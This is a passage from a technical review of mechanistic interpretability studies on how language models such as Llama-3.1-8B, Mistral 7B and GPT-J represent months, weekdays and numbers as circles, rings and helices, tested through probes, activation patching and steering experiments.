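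Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The task involves no dates or sums. The months already formed a circle in the principal components of the raw data, and the autoencoder's vectors for them formed one too. This arrangement is useful when dimensions are limited, because "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas". As they gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the vectors for the months moved towards right angles to each other, and the circle disappeared.

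Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish *presence-coding* features, which indicate whether something such as the word "March" is present, from *value-coding* features, from which one can read a number such as an angle. In their autoencoder, the months are presence-coding, and correlations in the text arrange them in a circle. The circles in modular addition networks are value-coding, because the pairs of numbers in the training data have no such correlations and the network needs the angles to add. Two circles can therefore look alike in a plot even though only one formed because the network needed it for arithmetic. The circle in GPT-2, which couldn't do the calendar sums, fits the description of presence-coding.

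### Six plus eight is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced how the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B calculates with months. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for "6+8=", and then converts 14 into February.

The addition happens at the last position in the prompt. The six arrives there at about layer 15, followed by August, and layer 18 combines them. To show this, Feucht and colleagues trained patches that copy a part of an activation spanning at most eight of its 4,096 dimensions from one prompt about months to another. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

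Each layer contains an *MLP*, a block of neurons that processes every position separately. The MLP in layer 18 takes in the month and the number of months and outputs something like the answer. Just before this MLP, copying the month had the predicted effect in 93.4% of test pairs, and copying the number of months did so in 97.5%. Just after it, the success rate for copying the month was about 80 percentage points lower, but copying the whole answer now worked in 85.2% of pairs.

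If the model had found the answer by rotating a circle of months, that circle should be visible at this point. Feucht and colleagues looked for it with the kind of probe Engels and colleagues had used. At the position of the word "August", they found the circle of months in many successive layers. At the last position, they could not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

Patches between different tasks showed that layer 18 produces a number. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a months prompt made the model answer February, and across all such sums the patched model was about as accurate as the unpatched model is on months. In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. Patches in this direction produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

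These results are more convincing than the patches within one task. The work of Sutter and colleagues gives reason to distrust a patch trained until it gives the desired answers, but neither patch here was rewarded in training for turning August into an 8. The training for months used only months prompts, and the training for addition used only sums.

When the model answered a months question wrongly, it had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month. Patching activations from these wrongly answered questions, such as "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), into an addition prompt gave the correct sum in 63% of cases.

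Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. All 28 contribute strongly to the part of the activation that holds the sum in ordinary addition. For months, 16 of them met the threshold for a strong contribution, and no other neurons in the layer did.

| Neurons switched off in the layer 18 MLP | Months, adding 1 to 12 | Ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
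| none | 81% correct | 95% correct |
| the 28 addition neurons | 37% | 24% |
| all except those 28 | 78% | 86% |

The neurons respond to a number's position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal arithmetic. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only these two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

Feucht and colleagues also steered the sum directly, using probes fitted only to ordinary addition. For "four months after March", changing the encoded sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all prompts, the steered answers followed the targets well. But this required making the circles ten times their normal size, and it largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January", so these circles alone don't fully control what the later layers do.

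### Do the two studies conflict?

The interventions in the two studies are compatible because they concern different stages. Engels and colleagues changed the month at its own position, before the model had copied it to the end of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues studied what happens after the copying. Both sets of results would follow if the model converts August's place on the circle to the number 8. Moving the activation to September's place should then turn the 8 into a 9 and the answer into March. One could check this by moving the month on the circle and then patching the resulting sum into an addition prompt, which should now give 15.

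This conflicts with the suggestion that models add by combining angles on a circle of months. Llama-3.1-8B does seem to add with angles, but on circles with decimal periods. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls this surprising, since the model already has a circle with twelve positions. It is less surprising if the twelve-position circle comes from the statistics of text, because the model would then have it whether or not it helps with addition.

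It is unclear how far the result extends. Engels and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may not share the mechanism they found in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues also found no early circle for the answer, but this is weaker evidence than their patches. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer to weekday questions only after subtracting everything that the two inputs explained separately. A probe limited to the five largest components could have missed a faint circle at layer 18 of Llama, but such a circle would not explain why the patched model answers 14.

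Another argument comes from the model's errors. Feucht and colleagues used prompts that added as many as 24 months. Llama-3.1-8B was always right when the count stayed within the year, but only 55% of the time when it passed December. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so they infer that the model still treats January as a start.

However, that pattern depends on the prompt or the model. In the test by Engels and colleagues, 78 of the 144 questions counted past December, and Llama 3 8B answered 77 of them correctly. With the other wording, Llama-3.1-8B answered only about two thirds of the same 78 combinations correctly. A model that adds first and converts afterwards can be perfectly accurate if it converts well, so the high score isn't evidence against that mechanism. But it shows that errors at the turn of the year are an unreliable sign of it.

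### The scale at each stage

"The model represents months on a circle" is thus true of some activations and false of others, even within a single answer.

| Stage | Relations visible in the activations | What interventions add | Scale supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month, at its own position | calendar order round a circle, in roughly equal steps | later layers can tell the twelve places apart | cyclic interval by its geometry, but only nominal by its demonstrated use |
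| The sum, at the last position in layer 18 | addition of whole numbers | the sum works in ordinary addition prompts, and 9 and 21 stay distinct | whole numbers with a fixed origin and unit |
| The answer, at the last position from layers 22 to 25 | a circle of months | no reported test of this late circle | cyclic, by its geometry alone |

The numbers 9 and 21 both lead to September, so a cyclic scale with a period of 12 would have to assign them the same value. But patching them into an addition prompt gives different answers. The decimal circles also group numbers in ways that don't match the months. The circle with period 10 puts 14 at the same point as 4 and 24, which lead to April and December, but puts 2 at a different point, even though 2 and 14 both lead to February.

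The origin is also fixed. On a cyclic interval scale, January could equally be 0, and the intermediate sum for February would then be 13. The patched model answers 14, so its activation encodes a particular numbering of the months as well as their relations to one another. Such a numbering is a convention that a model has to learn from text. The match is less neat for weekdays, where the sums are four higher than they should be if Monday is 1.

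The patches that gave 114 instead of 14 show a limit to this scale. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds here, because sums of months are always small (at most 36 in these questions). The activation may therefore distinguish whole numbers only within a range of about 100.

The network may not need a cyclic scale at the first stage. To convert August to 8, it only has to distinguish August from the other eleven months, and a table of twelve entries would be enough. Feucht and colleagues describe the conversion as such a table in their model of the algorithm, but they did not examine how the network carries it out. They also did not work out how the network gets from 14 to February.

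### Matching circles, different operations

In *Artificial Unintelligence?* (November 2026), Desai and Pendharkar asked whether two tasks with similar circles can use each other's computations. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions about nine cycles, including months, weekdays, musical notes and the alphabet. Each question required moving one or two places forwards or backwards.

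In Qwen, seven of the nine cycles passed the checks for accuracy and circular structure. A cycle passed the check for circular structure if a plane fitted on three wordings of the question did better on two new wordings than 95% of fits with shuffled labels. This is a weaker test than predicting the place of a value left out of the fit.

For each cycle, they then searched one layer for a small set of neurons that could largely replace the full layer on the task. For a typical pair of cycles, only about 12% of the neurons in either set were in both.

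The main experiment copied activations from one task to another. For example, while the model answered a months question, Desai and Pendharkar switched off the neurons they had found for weekdays, which made the right month less likely. They then set those neurons to the activations they had during a weekdays question that started at a similar point in its cycle. If the months question involved two steps forward, the weekdays question could involve two steps either forward or back.

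A score of 1 means the transplant restored everything the model had lost, and 0 means it restored nothing. Over 42 ordered pairs of tasks, transplants with the matching step scored 0.651 higher on average than those with a different step (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). Both kinds of transplant came from tasks with a circle, so an activation needed the right step, not just a circle, to be useful to another task.

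The months and the weekdays can both have a cyclic interval scale while the network applies different operations to them. A plot of the values doesn't show which operation comes next. Desai and Pendharkar tried to predict more precisely how well a transplant would work. For each set of neurons, they fitted a map of how it moves points in its circle's plane, but the similarity of two such maps had almost no correlation with transplant success (0.031).

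The small overlap between neurons is hard to compare with the 28 shared neurons in Llama, although the two results seem to contradict each other. The small overlap was found in Qwen, and a search for the smallest sufficient set can pick different neurons for each task when several sets would work. Desai and Pendharkar had only ten usable comparisons from Llama, too few to draw a conclusion about that model. The transplants also don't show what form the step takes. A weekdays activation might help with months because both tasks move two places around a circle, or because both add the ordinary number 2.

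## The ring of weekdays

Language models also arrange the days of the week in a ring, which Engels and colleagues found in the same search as the circle of months. Researchers usually study the ring by fitting a smooth curve through the centroids of the seven days. The curve includes points between Tuesday and Wednesday, and two studies from 2026 support different answers about whether those points represent anything.

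### Seven days or a continuous week

The answer affects what the ring measures more than it affects the scale type. Seven separate states can support a cyclic interval scale, which requires only equal steps from each day to the next. The seven days are then the only objects on the scale. If the ring instead measures time continuously, the objects are all the moments of the week, and we can also test whether the activation for 6 p.m. on Tuesday lies a quarter of the way from the activation for Tuesday noon to the one for Wednesday noon.

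Besides a curve, a continuous scale therefore requires some inputs that produce activations between those for the days. These activations must be in the right places, and later layers must treat them as intermediate values.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with distances between them. It assumes that values and activations match one to one, with nearby values having nearby activations. A variable with a value at every point of a circle therefore produces an unbroken loop of activations, while a variable with seven values produces seven separate points.

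The weekdays can form a ring even if they are only seven separate points. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the circle of months comes from word statistics that depend on a continuous variable, the time of year. But only the words have vectors, so the circle need not contain any points between the months.

A value between Tuesday and Wednesday could plausibly represent a time, such as late on Tuesday, or uncertainty about the day, as when a meeting is on either Tuesday or Wednesday.

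### The case for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues noticed that the weekday activations clustered at the corners of a seven-sided figure, with none in between. To test whether activations could fall between the corners, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, "very early" moved each day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. These results suggest that positions between the weekdays on the ring can correspond to times within a day. They don't show whether the model uses the shifts, or whether phrases unrelated to time would cause them too.

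In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the ring with the model's outputs. They gave 49 questions, such as "What day is two days after Monday?", to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activation at the last position in layer 28 of 32. For each answer, such as Wednesday, they averaged the activations and, separately, the output probabilities. They then fitted one closed curve through the seven average activations and another through the seven average outputs.

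The outputs also form a ring, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far apart two outputs are with the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = (1/√2) · √(Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two outputs give to day i, with one extra category for all other words. The distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that have nothing in common. Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, at 0.89 and 0.53.

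The correlation for weekdays is good evidence that activations and outputs share a cyclic order, but weak evidence about spacing. Suppose one ring has seven equal gaps and another has gaps of 44, 60, 48, 55, 46, 58 and 49 degrees. If we measure the distance between each of the 21 pairs of days the shorter way round, the two sets of distances still have a correlation of 0.99. The weekday correlation also gives little evidence about what lies between the days, because the intermediate points in the comparison came from curves fitted to the activations and outputs, not from running the network on intermediate activations.

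Steering tests those points directly. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day to another through 50 points along the curve and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability passed smoothly from each day to the next. When they moved the activation in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated words. By their measure, the outputs on straight paths strayed 2.7 times as far from the output curve as those on curved paths. They also searched for activations that would produce the outputs along the output curve, and the paths they found resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did.

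Part of the steering result follows from how Wurgaft and colleagues built the curve. It passes exactly through the seven centroids, so if each centroid produces its own day, steering along the curve must produce the days in the order the curve visits them. A curve through the days in alphabetical order would produce them alphabetically. The calendar order is still a real finding, because they took it from the first two principal components without using the labels. Steering adds information about the points between neighbouring days, where the output is mostly a mixture of those two days. A mixture of Tuesday and Wednesday indicates uncertainty about the day, not a time such as Tuesday night.

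Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* reports seven clusters among the activations and seven among the outputs, with a path fitted through each set, which is consistent with either view. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) steered models to random points on such paths, including points between days, and found the method competitive with the best alternatives. But their concept score measures only whether the resulting text is about the concept, so a point between Tuesday and Wednesday can score well if the text mentions any day.

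### Steps around the ring

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that the weekdays are seven separate states. Its first test builds on *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which found that activations in language models have stable regions. Small changes to the activation barely affect the output inside a region, but affect it strongly at a boundary. If the weekdays are separate states, each should have its own stable region.

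Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the layer 2 activation at the weekday around the ring and measured the change in the output and in the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. Equal movements had little effect near a weekday and a large effect between weekdays, so the response rose in steps.

They also measured sensitivity at many points on and around the ring using the *Jacobian*, a table of how fast each coordinate of the later activation changes with each coordinate of the earlier one. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, had seven minima, one at each weekday. The low-sensitivity regions extended beyond the ring like spokes.

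The contrast depends on the direction of the change. The table gives the sensitivity between weekdays as a multiple of the sensitivity at weekdays.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from its centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
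| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The steps are therefore large along the ring in two of the models, but the seven minima in overall sensitivity are shallow, and they are almost absent in GPT-2 XL.

Steps like these are evidence against a continuous interval scale. If later layers treated equal movements along the ring as equal differences in time, the response should be roughly even. But intermediate values could still exist in the right order, because stretching or squeezing the ring preserves cyclic order. Most of the change between two days would then occur in a short stretch of the arc. Ruling out intermediate values requires looking for inputs whose activations fall between the days.

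### Searching between the days

Gupta and colleagues first looked for times of day on the ring. Their prompts combined a clock time with a weekday, and they found the same pattern as Engels and colleagues, in which early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times shifted it towards the next. However, the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring measured time evenly and each day's centroid stood for noon, 11 p.m. would be 11/24 of the way to the next day, a shift of about 24 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", also caused shifts about as large as those from clock times.

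Most of the information about time lay outside the plane of the ring. When Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each hour, 99.8% of the variation among these averages was outside that plane. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the plane.

To find out which of these the model uses, they gave it prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted. Moving the weekday activation along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (72 seconds). Moving it by the same amount along the off-ring direction that separates late from early made the prediction 1.1 hours later one way and 1.8 hours earlier the other. A movement of that size can therefore change the predicted hour, but it had almost no effect along the ring. The model seems to represent the day and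 the time of day separately, as people do when they write "Wednesday, 18:00".

Gupta and colleagues searched for uncertainty using 6,720 prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed close to the spoke of one day or the other. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the prompt made one day certain. The average of all these activations could fall between two days even if no single activation did, so the researchers analysed the group near each day separately.

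Wurgaft and colleagues had found a related pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Questions that added more days made the model less certain of the answer, and the average activations for these questions formed separate rings, stacked roughly into a cylinder. In both studies, uncertainty moved activations off the ring instead of around it.

The uncertainty test is weakest for neighbouring days, where it matters most. Moving around the ring between days two apart could not sensibly encode uncertainty, because halfway from Monday to Wednesday is Tuesday. The arc between neighbouring days is a more plausible place to encode it. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with five other kinds of wording, the activations for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly into two groups.

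Gupta and colleagues also examined 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. They used about a third of these to find the plane of the ring and analysed the rest. At first, the activations seemed to spread into the gaps between days. Their typical distance from their own day's average was 0.65 times the ring's radius, while the averages of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This removed any shift that the preceding words caused equally in all seven days. The typical distance fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. The preceding words had mostly shifted the ring as a whole, without rotating it.

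This method could find intermediate values only at the names of the seven days. Other expressions, such as "midweek" or "the weekend", might lie between the days, as "winter" did between December and January in Mistral's circle of months.

Evidence from sparse autoencoders also leaves open whether the weekdays form a continuous ring or seven separate points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that individual autoencoder features each respond most strongly to one weekday, but the responses also overlap and vary smoothly. Features like these could cover either structure.

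### Why steering near the output looks smooth

Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth transitions in the earlier study to the layer that Wurgaft and colleagues chose, layer 28. This layer is close to the output, so a change in its activation changes the scores for possible next words almost directly. A change in layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can amplify some differences and suppress others.

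A simple calculation shows why a smooth transition near the output is weak evidence of intermediate values. Suppose that moving a fraction t of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday changes the scores of both days evenly, so that Wednesday's lead over Tuesday goes from −s to s. Language models convert scores to probabilities with exponentials, so Wednesday's share of the probability given to the two days is

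1 / (1 + e^(−s(2t − 1))).

With s = 2, this share is 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% at t = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With s = 10, it is below 1% at t = 0.25 and above 99% at t = 0.75. The same path can therefore produce a gentle slope or a sharp step depending only on s, and neither shape requires anything meaningful between the two days.

For the same reason, a step in the output probabilities alone would be weak evidence of separate states. The evidence is stronger because Gupta and colleagues also found the steps in the activations, where they became more pronounced from layer 3 to layer 31.

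They tested their explanation on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering at the weekday in layer 2 produced steps, and steering at the answer's position in layer 28 produced a smooth transition. This comparison changes both the layer and the position, and the two positions hold different information. In "What day is two days after Monday?", the weekday's position holds Monday and the answer's position comes to hold Wednesday. Still, Gupta and colleagues report that the steps sharpened with more layers between steering and measurement, which suggests that depth is at least part of the explanation.

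### Limits of the sensitivity test

The steps might come from the words the model can output. Moving around the ring strongly changes the scores of the seven weekday names, even in sentences where the model is very unlikely to output one, and these seven words could produce seven steps by themselves. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday names from the output, the effect became much smaller, so the names account for a substantial part of it. But the seven peaks remained, and random sets of other words showed the same pattern.

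The fitted curve may also follow the wrong path between the days. Modell and colleagues show that the weekday ring in Mistral looks circular in two dimensions but bends through a third. Seven points don't determine how the ring bends between them. If the network did represent intermediate times, the activations for those times might lie off the fitted curve, and high sensitivity between the days could mean only that the curve was in the wrong place. Gupta and colleagues accept that their result may depend on the method of interpolation, and add that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the places where natural activations occur.

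These objections affect the steps more than the time-of-day results. The time-of-day activations came from real prompts, and nearly all their variation with the hour lay outside the plane of the ring.

### The scale the ring supports

If the seven days were equally spaced, each gap would be 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The gaps that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama ranged from 44.3 to 59.8 degrees, or from 14% below the equal value to 16% above it. Whether that counts as equal spacing depends on the tolerance. Rotating any day's centroid by 51.4 degrees lands within 8.4 degrees of the next one. That would be accurate enough for a later layer that only had to identify the nearest day, because the error would have to exceed about 22 degrees, half the smallest gap, to change the result. But if the angle were used as a continuous measure of time, 8.4 degrees would be an error of nearly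 four hours.

The cyclic order is much more secure. For every ring they fitted, Gupta and colleagues looked for the shortest closed route through the seven centroids, and it always followed calendar order. In Llama, this included every layer from 2 to 28. The method uses distances between the full activations, so it doesn't require choosing a projection, and it finds the route without using the calendar. A random arrangement would match calendar order with a probability of 1 in 360. Layers of the same model aren't independent tests, but the result doesn't depend on picking a favourable layer.

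The evidence therefore supports a cyclic order of seven values, with steps equal only to within about 16%. This is at best a cyclic interval scale for whole days, and there is little evidence that the scale is continuous.

As with months, the geometry supports a stronger claim than the interventions do. Engels and colleagues placed Mistral's layer 5 activation at many angles and distances from the centre of the ring, and found that the answer depended on the angle. They recorded only the highest-scoring day, so the result shows that later layers can distinguish the seven directions, but not that they use equal steps. The order does have some effect near the output, where days that are neighbours on the ring also share more of the leftover probability. No experiment has yet shown that the model relies on equal steps.

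A single input could change the conclusion about continuity. For example, the activation for a prompt describing the night between Tuesday and Wednesday might fall halfway between the two days on the ring. If steering other prompts to that point in an early layer made the model continue as though it were midnight, the arc between the days would represent time. Researchers could also ask questions that involve fractions of a day, such as "What day and time is it 36 hours after noon on Monday?", because points on the arcs would be useful for answering them.

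Testing a variable that really is continuous would also help, and Gupta and colleagues suggest colour. Modell and colleagues found that an OpenAI text-embedding model's vectors for colours form a loop, in the same order as on a colour wheel. If the sensitivity test also found steps between neighbouring shades, steps would be a general feature of how networks process activations and would no longer be evidence against a continuous ring of weekdays.

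## The number helix

A straight line seems the natural shape for whole numbers because, unlike months and weekdays, they do not return to their start. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a line in three language models, together with several circles. They call the combination a generalized helix because an ordinary helix, like the wire of a spring, goes round a circle while it moves along a line.

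The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three represent a number below 100 as a single token, so each number has one activation per layer at its own position. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first looked at GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, just after the first layer. Splitting these into waves showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component rose in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100. They therefore proposed that the activation for a number a below 100 is

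e(a) = C·B(a), with
B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and each column of the matrix C is the direction in which one of them moves the activation. The first direction gives the line, and the other eight pair up to give four circles. The circle with period 2 is just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number. The helix includes period 100 partly because its wave was large and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

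At each layer, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and found C by linear regression. This regression predicts activations from the number, the reverse of what a probe does. Extra dimensions give a probe more weights to adjust, which is why it can put any twelve points on a circle. In this regression, extra dimensions add more coordinates to fit. For 100 numbers, 900 coefficients have to match 10,000 coordinates.

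The fit also passed two checks against overfitting. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked in interventions on the other 20%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not work at all.

The jump at 100 limits the range of numbers the helix describes. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region of activation space, so a rule that maps 98 to 99 may not map 99 to 100.

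### Replacing activations with the fit

To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt such as "12+30=" and replaced the activation at 12 with the helix's prediction for another number, such as 45. They then measured how much this raised the score of the new answer, 75. For comparison, they also inserted the real activation for 45, its first nine principal components, a fit with the circles but no line, and a smooth curve (a ninth-degree polynomial). For each method, the table gives the increase at its best layer in GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest increase from the real activation.

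| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, dropping the remainder | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix comes closer to the real activation than the nine principal components do, and the smooth curve is much further from it than either. Deleting the helix directions damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation.

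The helix does less well on division and multiplication, where the nine components beat it. On division, the smooth curve does as well as the helix. That makes sense, because dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder mostly requires knowing roughly how large a number is, which the curve preserves. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix to add, but that numbers may have further structure that other tasks depend on.

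### The proposed algorithm for addition

They argue that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm from modular addition networks. In GPT-J, the steps are:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position in the prompt. (An attention head is a component that moves information between positions.)
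3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The best evidence comes from the last position, where a helix for *a* + *b* with nine basis functions restored the right answer better at some layers than 27 principal components did. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b*. They suspect that it uses the angle-addition identities, which require multiplying periodic functions of *a* by periodic functions of *b*. The fit at the last position was also weaker in Llama, which may use other methods as well.

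Work on Llama-3.1-8B has since supplied part of the missing step. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found fall into groups, one for each period. Each group writes to the circle with its period, and its neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points at the sum's position on that circle. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, one reading in about 17 of the 28 neurons depends mainly on the first quantity being added and the other mainly on the second, so these neurons form the kind of product that the identities need. But for plain sums such as "6+8=", both readings in every neuron depend on both numbers.

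GPT-J's mistakes are further evidence for circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Suppose that each of the four circles adds cos(2πd/T) to the score of an answer that is wrong by d. The right answer then scores 4. An answer wrong by 1 scores 1.12, but an answer wrong by 10 scores 3.81, because it falls at the same point as the right answer on every circle except the one with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry. If so, answers that were 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but they were not.

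A model that added along the line would make different mistakes, and more of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line in GPT-J's activations that matched the numbers from 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997. When they added positions along it, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J gets over 80% right. A rough calculation shows why the line is too imprecise for addition. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. Three such errors affect each sum, one for each number and one for the answer, and together they come to about 2.7. The sum is right only if the total error is below half a unit, which happens about one time in seven.

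### Digits or waves

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) had earlier proposed that models represent each decimal digit of a number on a separate circle. Levy and Geva trained circular probes on numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on numbers left out of training. In base ten, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, their accuracy rarely exceeded 20%. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

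The two accounts are hard to tell apart with a probe. In a strict digit code, the circle for the tens digit stays still from 30 to 39 and then jumps by 36 degrees at 40. On the helix, the circle with period 100 turns by 3.6 degrees for every unit. But a probe can still read the tens digit from the helix without error if it subtracts 16.2 degrees from the angle on this circle, divides by 36 and rounds to the nearest whole number. For 39 this gives 3.45, which rounds to 3, and for 40 it gives 3.55, which rounds to 4.

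Levy and Geva also tested steps round the circle directly by rotating one digit's circle at a time. On prompts like "375+0=", they gave the circle a half turn, which should add 5 to that digit, dropping any carry, so changing the tens digit should give 325. The answer exactly matched the prediction for 10% to 15% of numbers, depending on the digit, compared with less than 1% for an intervention along a line. When they changed the hundreds digit, 47% of answers were close to the target.

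The helix may explain the many failures. Changing 37 to 32 requires a half turn on the period-10 circle, but it also changes the number from odd to even, and the intervention may not have changed the period-2 wave. Changing 37 to 87 leaves the components with periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, but should move the activation along the line. In both cases, the altered activation would combine parts of the representations of two numbers. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the models may contain a second representation.

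### How general the waves are

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe built on waves could identify numbers from their embeddings. The probe describes each number from 0 to 999 by a fixed set of sines and cosines, and is trained on some of these numbers to relate the waves to the embeddings. It identified the remaining numbers correctly almost every time, and was more accurate than probes that assumed a linear, logarithmic or binary code. Its accuracy was zero when the embeddings were shuffled, so its success does not come from flexibility alone.

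The one clear exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly show the pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add well without clear waves in its embeddings. OLMo 2 32B might build the waves in later layers or add in some other way.

In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted their embeddings to fit the pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. In a larger follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues found that a probe trained at one layer of a model usually works at others, except the first and last. They also moved the activations for multiplications and divisions that models had got wrong towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. At the best layers and strengths, this corrected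 up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The answers therefore seem to have a wave code too, so the weaker results for the helix on these tasks may reflect how the models process the inputs.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the clock algorithm. The researchers studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and argue that these models use a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of suitable answers. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. In Llama 3 8B, they could classify 91% of the most important neurons by such heuristics. Deleting the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other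 problems usually fell by less. They regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism.

Some of this disagreement is about how to describe the same neuron. A neuron that responds when the first number is even implements a heuristic, but it also reads the circle with period 2. The accounts differ in substance on whether the neurons build a representation of a + b together or promote answers independently. Feucht and colleagues' results favour the first view for the layer they studied, since no single neuron in a group identifies the sum by itself. A neuron that responds to a range of results is harder to explain with short periods, because its response has to depend on the size of the result.

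### Peaks that carry no information

A peak at period 10 does not by itself show that a model has a usable circle. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, but the same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text.

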